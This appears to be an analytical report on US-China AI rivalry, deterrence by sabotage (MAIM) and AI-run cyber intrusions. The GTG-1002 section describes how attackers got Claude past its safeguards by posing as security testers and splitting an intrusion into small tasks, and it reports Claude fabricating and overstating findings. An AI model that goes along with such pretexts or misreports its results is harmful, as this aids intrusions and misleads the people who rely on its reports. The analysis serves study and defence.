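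The Pentagon and Anthropic had a longer dispute over who decides how the military uses a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

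Hegseth relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under one of them. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

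Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The law in the California case applied only if the supplier had a bad motive, and the appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none. They held that the other law required only a reasonable judgement that the product posed a risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The same is true of almost any developer, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic.

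Anthropic has challenged the decision. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was still a supply chain risk.

Trump made the same demand for control in his June memorandum. He told agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. These steps fit the prediction if "control" means that the military can use a model as it likes, but less well if it means securing the best model, because the Pentagon pushed out one of the leading developers.

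In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking capabilities. The Pentagon did have alternatives, having agreed by May 1 to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The small gap between the leading American developers helps explain why officials could do without one of them.

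Elsewhere the administration has asked for much less. On September 29, 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name could mislead readers of *AI 2027*. The force's announced work is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. A related task force at the Justice Department has a clearer security role. It is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's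 *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

None of these bodies owns a frontier model or directs a company's research. Anthropic could list its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion while the Pentagon was calling it a security risk, which suggests that the United States is not about to nationalise its AI industry.

### Beijing's plans for AI

China's leaders also make AI a high priority, but they write mainly about using it. In October 2025, Communist Party leaders published their recommendations for the country's 2026 to 2030 five-year plan. They called for full implementation of "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, research, public services and government, and wanted China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. They also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies where China depends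 on others, including chips and basic software.

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus policy in August 2025. Its main targets are for adoption, with AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70% penetration in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy also calls for better models, more computing power and a strong open-source community, but it sets no date for reaching AGI or overtaking the United States. These targets suggest that China is not racing to build the most capable model.

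In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, that AI development should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications. He also called for a national mobilisation of resources to master advanced chips and basic software. It is hard to tell whether Beijing emphasises adoption by preference or because it lacks chips. Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American companies and would struggle to win a race decided by computing power, so leaders have good reason to compete in other ways. Their priorities could change if the shortage eased. They could also be pursuing a more ambitious project in secret, though a large one would need chips and researchers that outsiders might notice.

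The sizes of two Chinese state funds also suggest that chips are the bottleneck. A state-backed fund for the chip industry, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital, or about $47 billion. A national fund for AI companies, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan. These funds are only part of public spending, because local governments, state banks and state-owned companies also invest.

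Beijing has also sacrificed access to some chips, but to become less dependent on foreign suppliers. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it, although many developers wanted more computing power. This pressure slows work on frontier models in the short run but helps Chinese chipmakers in the long run. It may also have been a bargaining move, since Washington relaxed its chip export limits later that year.

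### The Chinese army and its contracts

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has an explicit doctrine for AI. Its theorists describe modern war as moving through three stages: mechanised warfare; "informatized" warfare, in which networks link weapons and commanders; and "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders decide faster than the enemy and unmanned systems do more of the fighting. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. The Communist Party's recommendations for the new five-year plan call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, and of ways to counter them.

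*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from April to November 2020. It estimates that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and describes this as comparable to American military spending on AI at the time. Most contracts were for specific tasks, such as analysing intelligence, steering unmanned vehicles or predicting when equipment would fail.

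The same centre later examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies were still the leading suppliers, but many civilian companies and universities had also won contracts. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Like the Pentagon, the PLA therefore seems to be adapting commercial AI for military use. These studies cover only contracts that the army chose to publish, so they would not show a secret programme to build a frontier model even if one existed.

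China's government has more routine control over AI companies than the American government does. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register many public AI services before launching them, mainly so that officials can control political content. Press reports in 2025 said that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, which suggests that Beijing sees their knowledge as a strategic asset. But the government also lets companies publish the weights of their best models, and its AI Plus initiative encourages open source. This implies that Beijing does not see sole possession of a model as the source of its advantage.

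### Whether being first matters

Beijing's approach may be better even for a country that wants to surpass its rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that produces it.

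Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries. Japan seemed ready to overtake the United States in the 1980s because of its strength in electronics and semiconductors, but American businesses adopted computers faster. He attributes such differences largely to education and training that produce many ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding ones. In an earlier article he found that China scored much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so AI Plus targets a real weakness.

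Ding's argument casts more doubt on whether racing is wise than on whether states will race. Leaders can pursue the wrong goal, and Trump's promise of a decisive advantage suggests that some of them think being first matters. Ding's cases also unfolded over decades. If AI brought a decisive military advantage all at once, as in one version of the model by Pruet and colleagues, a rival might have no time to benefit from wider adoption. Cyber operations are a more immediate exception, because a state with a superior hacking model can do great damage even if few of its businesses use AI.

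RAND argued in 2026 that the two countries are running five separate AI races. If so, a country can lead in one and trail in another, and the two governments may be prioritizing different ones. It would also be misleading to treat every AI policy as evidence of a contest over frontier models, since Hegseth's 30-day rule and China's 90% target are both efforts to put existing AI to use.

The table shows how well each country's conduct fits the first prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (fully). The scores are judgements, and the one for Chinese spending is the least certain because Beijing does not publish a defence budget line for AI.

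| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 2: Trump seeks a "decisive" AI advantage, but the National Security Strategy puts border security first | 1: AI is a national priority, mainly through adoption |
| Money | 2: very large requests, most of them without approval from Congress | 1: large public funds, with more for chips than for AI companies |
| Sacrifice | 1: tighter chip controls in November 2026, after concessions to protect trade relations | 1: pressure on companies to forgo Nvidia chips, for the sake of self-reliance |
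| Control | 2: brief export controls on two models and a fight over military use, but no state ownership | 2: registration of AI services and pressure on researchers, but companies may publish their weights |

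## Superintelligence Strategy: deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage

Neither Washington nor Beijing yet acts as if the next frontier model will decide which of them dominates the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) describes what could happen once they do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The three expect the state that is behind to sabotage the leader's AI project. The leader would expect this too, so it would not seek dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

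### Why a rival would attack and the leader would stop

The argument begins with a state that is about to build superintelligence alone. Its rivals have reason to fear for their survival whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it could use the system against its rivals, for example to design missile defences or track nuclear submarines. They might then be unable to strike back after a nuclear attack, and they cannot rely on a promise that the state's intentions are peaceful.

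Hendrycks and his co-authors think the greatest danger would come during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines a company that goes from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone else to close.

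The next premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. A frontier model needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most companies is poor. Hendrycks says that one undisclosed flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would let a spy see most of what goes on at the leading American developers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile and that fixing all these weaknesses would make a developer less competitive.

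*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage a rival's AI project, or threaten to, if they fear for their survival and can easily disable the project. A government that wants to dominate the world through AI would then hold back because it would expect its own project to fail.

This last step assumes that the leader will give in. Oscar Delaney states this assumption explicitly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In his version, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, so it turns to sabotage, and the United States backs down to avoid a third world war. He puts the chance that China will expect this loss at only about 70%. Even if China does expect it and is able and willing to attack, the United States might not back down.

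### The ladder, and whether states are already on it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of measures, each more aggressive than the one before:

- Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chip production, so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
- Open cyberattacks. Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a power plant nearby.
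- Physical attacks on data centres. The paper treats these as probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks calls them "pretty needless" in the interview.
- Wider hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Stealing model weights could serve the same purpose, since it narrows the gap without breaking anything. But Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the possibility of theft weakens the case for MAIM. If China can steal the best American model, the United States may never get a decisive lead, and China has less reason to risk a war.

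*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default regime and argues that it needs no treaty, only that states recognise the situation they are in. Yet in the interview Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar. The two statements are compatible if "default" means only that AI projects are vulnerable today. But deterrence also requires a rival government to know about the threat, since otherwise the threat can't change its behaviour.

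In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China seems to think this way so far. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Both governments' strategies, budgets and export rules are consistent with this.

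### A first strike instead of a second

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly fails four of them and may fail the rest. The table compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence on the points most relevant here.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
| The forbidden act | Launching nuclear weapons | AI progress that a rival finds too dangerous |
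| Visibility of that act | High, since missiles are hard to miss | High for data centres, low for better algorithms |
| Identity of the attacker | Usually clear | Often unclear if the sabotage is covert |
| Source of stability | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to one |

As the bottom row shows, MAIM reverses the usual advice about defence. A Cold War government could make war less likely by hiding its missiles in submarines, because an enemy then gained nothing by shooting first. Under MAIM, a government that protects its data centres appears to be preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because the superpowers kept the peace when neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to strike first.

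Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with MAD unfair. They say they borrowed the name to help readers understand the idea, but that the argument rests on features of AI. MAIM is a form of pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of it than people expect of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on a system they can verify.

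Hendrycks and Khoja's reply answers the objection that MAIM isn't MAD, but any kind of deterrence needs a forbidden act that both sides can recognise. They propose the intelligence recursion as that act. David Abecassis replies in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that developers will reach that point gradually, as each model takes over a little more of the research. A rival could always say that its latest model does only slightly more than the one before.

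Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But while people notice a power grid failure, they may not notice when a company's AI begins to do its research unaided, so a vague red line for AI could leave states unsure both where the limit is and whether a rival has crossed it.

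### Secret sabotage sends no message

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur might be. This argument has some merit. A shopkeeper on a street with many burglaries may stop stocking jewellery without knowing who the burglars are, but only if he knows about the burglaries.

Covert sabotage of an AI project may be mistaken for an ordinary failure, since training runs often go wrong anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count this as an advantage because it gives cover to attacks that leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. But engineers who mistake the damage for a bug will fix what they can and start again. The project will have lost time, but their government will have learned nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Even so, Dean expected both sides in *AI 2027* to start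 with covert sabotage.

Suppose the engineer does find evidence of sabotage but cannot tell who was behind it. Her government then knows that someone objects to the project, but not whom to negotiate with or what change would satisfy them. If the project is American, China is the obvious suspect, but Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country that might lose hope of keeping up and turn to desperate measures. A government that blames the wrong country could retaliate against one that had shown restraint.

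If the attacker claims responsibility, the victim receives the warning, but the victim's leaders must then explain to their public why they are letting a foreign power wreck a project worth billions. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before claiming an attack on an American data centre.

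The defenders of MAIM want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, discuss their red lines continually, and tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky work. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks fail, an early attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the earliest attack on the ladder is covert sabotage, which is the least able to show this.

It might help if the attacker told the other government confidentially what it had done and why, while denying everything in public. The victim's leaders would then know whom to talk to and would be under less pressure to retaliate. But to be believed, the attacker might have to reveal details that only the saboteur could know, and so expose its methods or agents. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend the kind of dialogue in which such an admission could happen, but they do not discuss whether or how a state should admit to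 an attack.

MAIM's open threat of sabotage could also cause inadvertent escalation when nobody has sabotaged anything. Once governments know that their rivals regard sabotage as legitimate, any unexplained failure becomes suspicious. A faulty batch of chips could set off a search for a Chinese agent, and failing to find one would not rule out sabotage.

### Seeing the danger in time

A state planning sabotage also has to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that a state can do this. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but they are an incomplete measure of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. The work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying can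 also cause a crisis itself, since an agent sent to watch a project can steal from it.

Arnold's best example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models required, so an analyst who counted chips would have underestimated the company. A mistake like this might lead the United States to act too late. American analysts might also see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project.

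Fear of acting too late creates pressure to act early. Each government may reason that its rival will attack if the rival thinks the government's own AI project is close to success, and conclude that it should attack first. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They also reject the fear that a breakthrough would come too suddenly for states to intervene, writing that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. As visibility improves, states could set earlier limits with a wider margin of safety.

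Whether this defence of MAIM works depends on what governments would do without the doctrine. If they would attack a threatening project anyway, an escalation ladder and some agreed limits can only help. If they would otherwise hesitate, as they seem to be doing now, a doctrine that tells them to be ready for sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous. The defence assumes that states would attack anyway, which is the part of the theory with the least evidence.

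Inspections would make false alarms less likely, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it needs inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and develop into agreed inspections. That could work for a large data centre, which a satellite can find, but it would be much harder for an algorithm.

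### Delay, and the risk of war

Even a well-timed attack may not achieve much. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies, so they can return to a version from before the damage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, which had a single well-understood target, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, and an operator who notices an attack can switch off the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress, though he admits that this is a small sample.

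*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, argues that a state threatened with attack has little to lose by continuing its AI project, since stopping out of fear would also mean losing the project.

If a government believes that success would be worth 20 times what the project costs, it gains on average from trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 20. To deter it, an attacker would need to stop the project more than 95% of the time. Less reliable sabotage might deter cautious leaders, as Abecassis allows. But MAIM is meant for a situation in which leaders believe that the prize is control of the world, and the more they think it is worth, the less a moderate risk of failure will discourage them.

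In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, the others would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that a state facing such a response would not go ahead. The three benefits are real, but they are more modest than the original claim that no power would dare to attempt a monopoly. A state that ignores every warning is also the one most likely to end up in a war.

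The RAND authors consider war the most serious problem. Mazarr, restating their case, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI progress will never be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The RAND authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's AI with near-paranoia.

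Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance has already threatened everyone else, so sabotage can be a proportionate response, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes. This might persuade a neutral observer that an attack was justified, but the victim may not agree, and escalation depends on what the victim does. Their comparison with Iran's nuclear programme, made in September 2025, has also become less reassuring since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026.

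### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have since proposed ways to avoid both an all-out race and a standoff based on sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable and to develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

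Mazarr's more detailed version, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also spend more on intelligence about Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and protect its AI infrastructure by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating it. He would also make society as a whole resilient, so that power, water and other essential services could keep running through an AI-enabled attack.

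Mazarr wants AI projects hidden and protected, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends putting data centres in remote places, where an attack on their power supply would not black out a city, and keeping AI projects visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's plan has an advantage when the attacker is unknown, because a country that can absorb an attack has more time to find out who did it.

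The weakness of resilience is that a rival who sees data centres being put behind concrete may conclude that their owner is preparing for dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict. Mazarr's main answer is that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give anyone absolute power. If he is right, there is little reason for pre-emptive attacks and his plan looks sensible. But if a recursion can produce a decisive lead within months, China would be relying on an American promise that it has no good way to enforce. Mueller and Mazarr also wrote the 2025 critique of MAIM with Rehman, so the two alternatives come from the same small group of researchers.

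### The data centres in the Gulf

States have now attacked data centres, though for reasons other than stopping a rival's AI project. On March 1, 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes knocked out two of the three clusters of data centres in AWS's Emirates region. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

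More strikes followed. WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a Spanish version of a CNN report, counts at least five data centres hit in the region by August, including one in Iran that the United States attacked. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets that included sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. After a second strike on Amazon's Bahrain site on July 21, Iran said it had chosen the site because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence.

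That motive does not fit MAIM. Iran was at war and trying to hurt an enemy's armed forces and the economies of that enemy's partners. It did not claim to be stopping anyone from building superintelligence, and the sites it hit mainly served customers in the region. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists disruption to banking, payments, food delivery and business software. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but it has not said whether the strikes affected its work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise attributes the attacks to the sites' civilian and military roles.

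The attacks do support the premise that data centres are vulnerable. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, found the Amazon sites still mostly offline after six months. The attacks also weaken Wildeford and Delaney's point that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. But losing a commercial cloud site for months is not the same as losing a frontier AI project, whose developer may have copies of its model elsewhere. There is also now talk in the Gulf of building data centres underground, a response closer to Mazarr's advice than to that of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

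The attacks reveal little about covert sabotage, since Iran openly confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged the training of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because the covert attacks that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes would look like ordinary bugs. It is more informative that there is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has threatened to disable the other's AI project if it went too far.

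## Two AI-run intrusions and how investigators traced them

No sabotage of a frontier AI project has come to light, but investigators have documented intrusions against other targets in which AI models carried out much of the attack. Two of them help test the second prediction, that AI will make covert attacks cheaper and harder to trace. Anthropic reported the first in November 2025 and blamed a group working for the Chinese state. Google reported the second in November 2026 without attributing it to any group or state.

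### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. The company spent about ten days mapping the activity, closing accounts and warning victims. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, called the attackers GTG-1002. They had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

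The operators had built a framework that divided an intrusion into small tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. They told the model they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, so that each task looked legitimate. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by likely value to an intelligence service.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the model's share, and the figure could change a lot depending on whether one counts commands, hours or results. The few human decisions matter more for attribution than the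 model's share does, because they show that somebody wanted these organisations' secrets.

Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. He thought that once it was built, one person could do the work of a team of about ten. But Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Someone had to check its results, which used up part of the time it saved.

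Anthropic said it had high confidence that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. China denied involvement, as it probably would have done whether or not it was responsible. More importantly, Anthropic published very little that would let outsiders check its conclusion. Security companies usually attach indicators of compromise to such reports, so that other defenders can search their own networks and compare the intruders with groups they already track. Anthropic attached none, an omission that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticised. The company also first reported that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

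Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details that could expose victims or reveal to the attackers how it had caught them. But readers then have to trust the attribution of a company that sells AI for cyber defence. *Who Owns This Agent?*, the 2026 paper on tracing agents, more cautiously calls the group a "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored one.

Anthropic's records should be much better evidence of what the attackers did than of who employed them. Unlike a victim's logs, a model company's logs may show why the intruders broke in as well as how, because the operators have to tell the model what to look for. But an account identifies its user only through details such as an email address, a payment and an internet address, all of which a careful spy would disguise. To link the attackers to the Chinese state, Anthropic must have relied on other evidence or on a judgement about who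 would want this information.

### exploit_agent and the Russian comments

Google's analysts also found the second system from the attackers' side, this time because the attackers had carelessly left a staging server, where they kept their tools, open to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, drew on this server, which hosted a set of cooperating AI agents that Google called exploit_agent.

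The system waits for software makers to publish security fixes. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the agents compare a program's code before and after a fix, infer what was wrong, then write and launch an attack on the flaw. Their victims are therefore organisations that have not yet installed the fix. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that finding previously unknown flaws is a different and harder task.

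Otto calls the operation the first cyberattack run by AI with no human involved at any stage. In the sentence he quotes, Google says only that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities for the first time. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords, keeping access to a hacked website and removing other attackers who had got there first. But according to NDTV, Google did not disclose the number of victims or establish that exploit_agent's own attacks had produced the stolen data. A person may have taken some or all of it by ordinary means.

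Google's other statements also suggest that the step was modest. As recently as September, its analysts had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In the November report, they expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the next three to six months (Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*). The attackers also labelled exploit_agent a "pilot" in one of their files. Google has a commercial interest in making the step seem larger. Its short public statement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, goes straight from the finding to a product that defends against such attacks.

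Two clues to the attacker's identity were weak evidence of state involvement. Some comments in the system's files were in Russian, but many people outside Russia speak Russian, and many Russian-speaking hackers work for themselves. The data on the server suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. French media might interest Russian intelligence, but a thief could also make money from the sites' passwords. Criminals competing for the same machines would also have at least as much reason as spies to evict rival attackers.

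Comments are also among the easiest clues to plant. One Russian comment on the server told the user to enter the access keys in the file instead of in a chat, which sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant. If an assistant did write it, the use of Russian shows only which language someone asked for.

Google therefore described the attackers only as "Russian-speaking" and accused no government. A day later, the American magazine Human Events went further in an article by Stevenson (2026), *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*. Its subheading connected Google's warning with a series of technical outages in the United States, although the known targets were French. Some readers could have concluded that Russia was attacking America with AI.

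France's cyber agency, ANSSI, had already explained why such clues may be weak evidence. In a 2026 report on the previous year, it wrote that the line between state and criminal attackers was blurring, that specialised groups were sharing tools and methods, and that attackers did not always tell the truth when they claimed responsibility.

### What has become cheaper

Both cases support the prediction that AI reduces the effort needed to mount an attack. By August 2026 attackers could download ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to test a network's defences, instead of building their own framework. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had used it against banks, government bodies, defence companies and hospitals, among others (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)).

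Individuals can now attempt attacks that used to need a team. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites a lone operator who used Claude Code together with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. In September 2026 the security company GreyNoise reported that somebody had used hundreds of AI agents to attack PaperCut, software that manages printers, and compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. According to NDTV, the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours, and later got into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

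So investigators can no longer infer from a campaign's scale that a large organisation was behind it. Its quality may still be a clue for a while, since the frameworks Google studied exploit simple flaws and nothing in these cases resembles the engineering in Stuxnet.

Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to that rise, but the count alone doesn't show how much, because it includes attacks carried out without AI.

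### Who holds the records

The attackers in the GTG-1002 case used a hosted model, which a company runs on its own computers for paying customers. The company can record the input, answer, time, session and account for each request, so its investigators can find an intrusion that the victims have missed. They cannot see what the attackers' other tools do, or what happens on the victims' networks unless the attackers report it back to the model.

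Attackers can make these records less useful while still using hosted models. One China-linked espionage group used a program to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security. Each company would have had a record of only some of the group's questions.

Others use stolen passwords and access keys to work through somebody else's account. This makes their activity look like the legitimate customer's, as Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* points out. One intruder used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for about three weeks and consumed an estimated $600,000 in credits. Criminals also resell such access through underground shops. Buyers don't have to give the model company a name or a payment card, but their prompts still pass through the company's computers and may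 reveal what they are after.

If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no outside company has the prompts. The table lists the main possibilities.

| How the attackers run the model | Who else has records of its use | Where those records lead first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, own account | The model company | The account holder, who may have used a false name |
| Hosted model, stolen account | The model company | Another victim |
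| Open-weight model rented from a hosting service | The hosting service | The account holder, if the service cooperates |
| Open-weight model on a victim's hacked cloud servers | The cloud company, but probably without the prompts | Another victim |
| Open-weight model on their own machines | Nobody | Nowhere |

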